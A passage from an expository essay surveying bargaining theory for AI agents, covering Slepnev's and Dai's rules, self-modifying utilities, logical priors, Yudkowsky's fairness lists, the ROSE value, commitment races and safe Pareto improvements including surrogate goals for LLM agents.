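With more players, the core can be empty. Two days before Slepnev's post, Yudkowsky had described a puzzle he got from the economist Robin Hanson, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who were left out, and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six members of the new majority gain, but their deal can be overturned too, because whenever an agent holds some pie, six of the other nine can vote to take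 it and share it.

Commenters suggested that the cycle could be stopped if the first six promised not to defect, or if everyone settled for a tenth, knowing that whoever reopened the question might end up with nothing. A binding promise would hold a coalition together, but it doesn't determine which six agents form it. The Shapley value gives each agent a tenth, since the ten are interchangeable. Yet any six of them could vote that division down and take a sixth each, so even a rule with attractive axioms can fail the same test as Slepnev's.

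### Rewriting one's own utilities

Dai also raised the problem that an AI might gain by changing its utility function before bargaining starts. Under Slepnev's rule, a player that comes to value its favourite outcome less has a smaller range and therefore a larger weight.

For example, suppose two AIs can choose among outcomes worth (0, 12), (4, 11), (8, 6) and (12, 0), or lotteries between them. Their ranges are equal, so the rule picks the highest total, (4, 11). Now player 1 rewrites itself to value the last outcome at 9 instead of 12. The weights become 4 to 3 in its favour, and the weighted sum is 50 for (8, 6) and 49 for (4, 11). The rule switches to (8, 6), so player 1 has doubled its payoff by lowering the value it places on an outcome the rule would not have picked anyway. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because player 1 has changed how it values one outcome relative to the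 others.

Slepnev didn't think this objection was serious. Players in many games can gain by handicapping themselves, for example by burning their own bridges, as Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Dai thought the rule was easy to fix. The new rule's choice would be the result of applying the original rule to the utility functions the players would want to adopt under it. Nobody would then gain by modifying themselves beforehand.

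The new rule may lack the properties that made the original attractive. Dai replied that the original never really had them among self-modifying AIs. Slepnev pointed out that each player's best modification depends on what the others do. The repair therefore requires solving a game of simultaneous self-modification, and if that game has several equilibria, someone has to choose between them.

A measure of well-being that agents couldn't alter would prevent this kind of manipulation. One commenter wanted fairness to rest on comparisons of well-being, since a speck of dust in Adam's eye is obviously less bad than Eve being tortured. Dai asked how anyone would measure the well-being of self-modifying AIs. The commenter had no suggestions and was unsure whether they cared about the AIs' well-being anyway.

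### What merging can enforce

On 31 July 2009, Dai returned to enforcement in "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation". Tim Freeman had proposed a way for an AI to prove what code it runs. The AI lets another AI supervise the construction of a replacement with known code, then shuts down and gives the replacement everything it owns. Dai observed that two AIs could use the same process to build the joint successor described in his 2008 merger proposal. He had revived that proposal days earlier, in a comment on Slepnev's next post, *Freaky Fairness* (2009).

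Neither AI will want to go first in handing over its resources. Dai proposed programming the successor to carry out the joint plan only if both AIs hand over their resources. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted alone, so the AI loses nothing by going first.

When a commenter objected that the AIs would still have to bargain over a plan, Dai replied that he was only trying to remove the need for courts.

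In the comments, Benja Fallenstein and Slepnev worked out what two players can enforce. They modelled a merger as a game in which each player submits a fallback strategy and a joint plan, which may include lotteries. If the joint plans match, the successor carries out that plan. Otherwise, each player uses its fallback.

The answer depends on each player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. No equilibrium can give a player less than this, because the player would switch to the strategy that guarantees it. Any outcome that gives both players at least their security levels can be an equilibrium. Each player submits a plan to produce that outcome, with a fallback that holds the other to its security level even if this lowers the player's own payoff. Neither player then gains by submitting something else.

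Dai had conjectured that sharing source code and merging are equally powerful, and in this model they support the same outcomes. Programs that read each other's source code can also run a fair lottery. Each contributes a random number from 0 to n − 1, and they use the remainder when the sum is divided by n to pick the outcome. If one number is uniformly random, so is the result. Dai noted that they must exchange numbers simultaneously, since otherwise the second player could choose its number to get the result it wants.

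In the original prisoner's dilemma, both security levels are 1, because a defector always gets at least 1. The players can therefore enforce (2, 2), but also (1, 2.5), (2.5, 1), everything on the frontier between them, and wasteful outcomes such as (1, 1). If the paperclip and staple AIs can guarantee themselves only what they expect from war, a merger can enforce any of the deals they were already choosing between.

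### Bargaining before or after learning the facts

Which deal agents prefer can also depend on how much they know when they make it. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Dai asks you to imagine waking up as a paperclip maximizer. Omega, the reliable predictor from his earlier example, has computed the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put you in charge. Had the digit been even, the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and a staple maximizer would have been in charge. You check the digit and confirm that it is odd.

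A staple maximizer now asks you to hand over control. It argues that you would both have agreed to swap before you knew the digit, since an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is far better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. The argument resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. But Dai asks how much ignorance we should pretend to have. Should you honour the deal you would have made if you hadn't known the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2? And if the staple maximizer is wrong, should you have refused to swap even before you knew the digit?

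If Omega had tossed a coin, an AI using UDT would hand over control, because that policy looked best beforehand. When Omega uses a digit of pi, what the AI does depends on the version of UDT. In the original version, an AI that has computed the digit gives no weight to the case where the digit is even, so it keeps control. Dai pointed out that if the same AI could rewrite itself before computing the digit, it would become one that hands over control. An AI using his later version, UDT2, chooses which program to run next instead of which action to take, and it hands over control without any rewriting.

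One commenter had argued for keeping control, because both maximizers now know the digit and should use that knowledge, and because the staple maximizer has nothing left to offer. The commenter became less confident after Dai's point about rewriting. Knowing the digit seems to eliminate the 10²⁰ prize whatever the digit is, and the commenter thought there should be some way to keep the prize available. After changing their mind several times, the commenter admitted to being confused, and Dai said he was similarly confused.

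Others thought the story left out important details. One argued that you should hand over control if Omega picked the digit's position at random, but that the answer may depend on Omega's motives if it looked for an odd digit. Another observed that about half of all such digits are odd, so agents that hand over control do better across many problems of this kind. The reply was that the question was about this one problem, not the others. There was also no deal to honour unless the staple maximizer would have handed over control in your place.

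Slepnev sharpened the case for handing over in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Suppose an AI that can't compute the digit has to write a successor that can, and the successor will face Omega's $100 demand with an even digit in place of heads. Deciding whether the successor should pay amounts to deciding whether to take a bet with an average gain of $4,950, so the AI will write a successor that pays. The successor must then keep paying even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. To be this consistent, it seems to need a "logical prior", a fixed set of starting beliefs about mathematical facts.

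Those starting beliefs determine the answer to Dai's question about how far to go. If a paperclip maximizer values each paperclip equally, it should hand over control unless its starting beliefs made it at least 99.99999999% sure that the digit was odd. An AI will therefore hand over control if it started out treating the millionth digit as a toss-up, but not if its starting beliefs already included the digit, as any sensible starting beliefs include 1 + 1 = 2.

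In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev suggests that an AI could inherit its prior from creators who couldn't do the computation. He and Paul Christiano designed an algorithm that weighs its options under several mathematical theories at once, including false ones such as ordinary arithmetic plus the wrong parity for a digit of pi. The algorithm would pay Omega, but would still compute the digit if someone offered it a straightforward bet.

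Building such a prior is difficult. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a method that gives higher probability to sequences that short programs can generate. A short program can generate the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it is much more complex. The prior therefore already gives the correct digits high probability, so it can't be used to reason about the case where one of them is different. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) proposes a replacement for the workshop's prior.

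A simpler policy is to stay updateless about observations but update on computations. An AI that followed it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would keep control in Dai's problem and forgo the swap, but defenders of the policy doubt that such cases are common. Critics of full updatelessness add that any starting beliefs will omit much about a complicated world, especially about the other agents in it, so they are a poor basis for permanent commitments.

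Dai's practical example was two people who are building an AI together and don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each person's goals. They could fix the weights on their utility functions now, or let the AI set the weights with a bargaining solution later, when it knows more.

Suppose the AI will have 100 units of resources to use for Alice or Bob. Each unit can produce 10 utils for one of them or 1 util for the other, but nobody has yet computed which of them gets 10. If they fix equal weights now, the AI will give everything to whoever benefits more, so with even odds each expects 500 utils. If they wait until the answer is known and use the Nash solution with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the AI will split the resources equally and each expects 275 utils. Fixing the weights gives both a higher expected utility, but one of them will end up with nothing.

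It also works well only if they have foreseen the possibilities correctly. If a unit turns out to be worth 1.01 utils to Alice and 1 to Bob, equal weights give Alice everything because of a 1% advantage. Keeping the two utility functions separate until the AI knows more would avoid this.

The gains also depend on the odds. If both think the fact is 90% likely to favour Alice, fixing equal weights now is worth 900 to Alice and 100 to Bob, against 455 and 95 if they wait. Bob gains only 5 while Alice gains 445, so he will probably ask for a larger weight. If they also disagree about the odds, they can't agree on what each stands to gain.

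## Cooperation without an agreed standard of fairness

Suppose no bargaining solution is privileged, and two agents use different ones. In the example where Bob can't get more than 50, Alice follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and claims 66.7, while Bob follows Nash and claims 50, but there is only 100 to divide. Both rules treat the players symmetrically, and neither agent is trying to cheat. If each refuses to take less than what it considers its fair share, both get nothing.

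### Accepting a deal you think unfair

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed a way for such agents to keep most of the gains. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents that know each other's source code. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate, which the first agent considers fair, and 8 if both always defect. The second agent will cooperate in only three rounds but wants the first to cooperate in all four, which would give the first 9 and the second 14. The first agent should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because if it accepts, every agent that knows its code will offer it the same deal.

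Suppose the other agent honestly thinks it is fair for you to get 11 and for it to get 13, to use Yudkowsky's round numbers. Accepting that deal would also reward agents for skewing their idea of fairness. But you can safely accept a deal that gives you 10 and the other agent 11, because it would have got 12 by agreeing to your fair deal. The other agent can safely accept too, because you get less than the 11 it thinks you deserve. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept a deal you think unfair only if it leaves the other side worse off than your fair deal would.

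To apply the rule, each agent prepares a list that starts with the deal it considers fair and gets worse for both sides at every step, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists should meet.

Yudkowsky later included a version for take-it-or-leave-it offers in a work of fiction, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* adapts it to a pot of ten units. If you think 5–5 is fair and someone demands 6–4, you accept with a probability just under 5/6. They then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so they would have done better by offering an even split. You expect about 4 × 5/6 = 3.3, whereas always refusing would get you nothing. If they demand 7–3, you accept with a probability below 5/7, by a slightly larger margin than before, and expect about 2.1.

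With the 6–4 demand, the pair loses an average of about 1.7 of their ten units. The lists can waste less because they allow outcomes other than 6–4 and nothing. If the penalties are tiny, you get almost 4 and the other agent gets almost 5, so the pair loses only about one unit. Each gets roughly what the other thinks it deserves, as Stuart Armstrong proposed in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. The waste grows with the disagreement. If both agents think they deserve 7, each gets 3 and the pair loses four units.

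Armstrong's version has no penalty, so an agent loses nothing by demanding too much. That is risky if some agents are pushovers. Suppose one agent in ten always accepts 6–4 and the others hold the demander to exactly 5. Demanding 6 then yields 5.1 on average. To make that demand unprofitable, the other nine have to accept it with a probability below about 0.81, which also increases the losses from honest disagreements.

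To set the penalty, you have to know what the other side wants and what else it could do. If the demander can get 3 units elsewhere after a refusal, accepting 6–4 with probability 5/6 gives it 5.5 on average, and the probability must be below 2/3 to deter it. If it needs 6 units for a project and 5 are useless to it, no positive probability will deter it. In Yudkowsky's example, selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price is no penalty if the shop next door will sell the buyer the other half on the same terms.

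Yudkowsky also assumes that a "magical" solution has already determined which deal is fair. An agent who thinks a 9–1 split is fair can defend it with the same policy. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why someone who publishes a policy first would settle for half.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor, whose general solution rewarded threats, proposed one that was more resistant to them in September 2022. The ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction, is defined first for games in which players can pay each other in money they value equally. One player, picked at random, has the initiative. This player chooses an action, expects the other player to respond selfishly, and pays the other player just enough to do what is best for the pair instead. The other player can then propose the best joint plan overall and keep whatever value that adds.

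Let T be the highest total the players can reach, and let S₁ and S₂ be the most that each can extract when it has the initiative. Averaging over the two orders gives player 1

½T + ½(S₁ − S₂).

Suppose Bob chooses between two projects, and all Alice can do is pay him. The first project gives Bob $40 and Alice $20, while the second gives Bob $30 and Alice $70, for the highest total of $100. If Alice has the initiative, she can pay Bob $10 to choose the second project, which leaves her with $60. If Bob has it, he can get only the $40 that the first project gives him. Alice's ROSE value is therefore $50 + ½($60 − $40) = $60, and Bob's is $40.

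If Bob had a third project that also paid him $40 but cost Alice $60, this threat would raise his CoCo value from $60 to $100. His ROSE value would stay at $40, because the new project would be no better for him than the first.

Diffractor's earlier fix, which starts from selfish play and splits the gains equally, also gives Bob $60 at first. But if the third project paid him one cent more than the first, the third would become his favourite and his share would jump to about $100, while his ROSE value would rise by only one cent.

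For games like this one, where one player can only pay, Diffractor proved that no other solution meets five conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal and give both players at least their security levels. It must not change when a player gains a duplicate option or a costless button for destroying the other player's utility. Having more options must never leave Bob worse off.

These conditions give Alice the whole gain from cooperating. As one reader pointed out, a baker whose only alternative is to throw a loaf away would have to sell it for a cent. The reader suggested agreeing on a price before baking to avoid this.

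Diffractor also stipulated some of the rules. Each player has the initiative half the time, and the player who has it treats the other as a naive maximiser, although the other could commit to a policy too. Diffractor stops there because further rounds of this reasoning lead both sides to threats. Some threats still work, since Alice might find an action that ruins Bob unless he responds as she wants, but her payoff from this is proportional to what she gains, not to the harm she could do.

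Without a common currency, a game can have several ROSE points. Diffractor tentatively suggests that the players bargain over which one to use, in as many rounds as they need, with less at stake each time. A reader objected that one stubborn player could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount left in dispute.

### Fixing a demand early

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in 2023 that even very capable agents could end up in this kind of conflict. His first premise is that risking conflict can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a mistake. Suppose two agents are dividing ten units and get nothing if their demands add up to more than ten. If everyone accepts an even split, demanding 8 yields more on average than demanding 5 if more than 5/8 of other agents would give in.

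His second premise, which also underlies commitment races, is that an agent that waits to learn the other's demand loses the chance to influence it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. They could make the demands revocable in case they conflict, but an AI that will back down encourages others to demand more.

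The third premise is that capable agents may not expect the same things of each other. They may have met different agents in the past, or had to commit before they had time to think. Even agents with the same decision theory may apply it differently. So two agents can each expect the other to give in, and both demand 8. Being updateless doesn't prevent this, because two agents that refuse to take each other's demands into account are playing Chicken.

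Economists have found that conflict can arise even when agents know exactly what each other wants. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, models a player who claims resources and another who sees the claim imperfectly and decides whether to contest it. In the model, conflict sometimes occurs, and it is more likely when the claim is harder to observe.

Yudkowsky's policy deters only agents that take it into account. If the other agent has already locked in a demand for 8, accepting with probability 5/8 gives you an expected 1.25 units but can't change the demand. In 2026, a reader argued that no rational agent would threaten someone who follows such a policy. DiGiovanni replied that the threatener may have committed to the threat while expecting a different policy.

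The same problem would arise if agents tried to agree in advance to use Yudkowsky's lists. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs: Friendly, which has human values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down in an ordinary negotiation. If Clippy agrees to use the lists, Friendly may demand more, knowing that they'll avoid the worst conflict, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the lists.

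DiGiovanni accepts that symmetric demands are safer because more kinds of agent accept them, and he doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. He also thinks evolution tends to favour agents that value symmetric fairness. But possible minds vary widely, and for some the gains from exploiting others may outweigh the risk of conflict. This seems right, though it leaves open how common such minds would be. Symmetry also doesn't always prevent a clash, as when Alice claims 66.7 and Bob claims 50.

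### Making conflict cheaper

Agents that can't agree on a deal might still agree to make disagreement less harmful. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

For example, the paperclip and staple AIs could bargain as before, but agree to simulate a war if talks fail and accept the result. The paperclip AI would take control in the 30% of cases where it would have won, and the staple AI in the 10% where the staple AI would have. In the remaining 60%, where a real war would have ruined both, they could hold a lottery for control. Both would do better than in a real war, and any deal they would have reached peacefully would stay the same.

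DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that agents don't need a shared idea of fairness to benefit from a safe Pareto improvement. They keep their original demands, so they don't have to agree on who deserves what, or even on who would have backed down.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. If both drivers expect to win, neither will agree to settle it with a coin toss. But they could play a substitute game in which the payoffs −9, 1, 3 and 5 become −2, 3, 4 and 5. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same incentives and should play as before. Neither does worse, because no payoff is lower than it was.

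The better payoffs in this example come from an extra option that raises the highest total from 6 to 8. One player has this option but would never choose it when acting alone. The players commit to use it where necessary and to compensate each other.

Without the extra option, the players can sell the benefit of avoiding a crash to an outsider. If both choose to drive straight in the substitute game, they play a safe outcome instead of crashing, which saves 24 units, and pay those 24 to the outsider. This leaves them with −9 each, so they have as much reason as before to avoid both driving straight. If the outsider expects each player to drive straight with probability 1/6, the right to the payment is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 of a unit. The players can share that price whatever the outcome of the game.

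Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes and found that substitute games with payments produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) bases such improvements on commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who chooses which game other people will play.

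Another kind of safe Pareto improvement redirects threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal, which makes it care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way, but carrying out the threat no longer hurts Bob.

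In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested ways of giving language models a surrogate goal on 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning a model to respond to surrogate and ordinary threats in the same way worked much better than simply instructing it to do so. Having the model translate a surrogate threat into an ordinary one, then respond to the translation in a separate prompt, also worked much better than instruction, and had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour than fine-tuning. For a surrogate goal to work, the rival must also believe that the agent has it.

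### When each agent has reason to agree

Even if everyone would gain from a safe Pareto improvement, an agent may worry that agreeing to one will encourage others to bargain harder. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for conditions under which each agent would still want to take part. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting, with three slots worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to the people they represent. No meeting is worth (0, 0), and that is the result if each assistant insists on its own side's favourite slot. But the assistants can run programs that check for such a clash and switch to a better outcome, here the third slot, if both programs propose it.

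Under certain assumptions, each player has reason to accept a fallback that gives everyone at least the lowest payoff they could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each player. An agent that holds out and gets only this payoff does no better than if it had given in completely.

This guarantee is valuable when conflict is worse than surrender. It adds nothing when two agents are dividing ten units, because giving all ten to the other agent is Pareto-optimal, and failing to agree leaves an agent no worse off than that.

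The assumptions are also demanding. Agents must commit independently, be able to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and expect that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni adds in the 2026 agenda that the paper's main algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

Another open question is what an agent must promise before others will join. It might promise to make the same demand whether or not they take part. But an agent could keep that promise by always demanding 60%, even though it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the others would stay out. Some researchers think the promise should rule this out too.

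DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers will rule these out by committing too early. For instance, a ban on AIs changing their own values might also prevent them from adopting surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments.

Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the simulated war, the AIs have to decide how to share the 60% of cases that would have ended in ruin. An equal share gives the paperclip and staple AIs overall chances of 0.6 and 0.4, while a share in proportion to their chances of winning the war gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Both are better than fighting, but the paperclip AI prefers the proportional share and the staple AI prefers the equal one. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments, allowing payments tended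 to make this choice harder, because it gave the players more ways to divide the gains.
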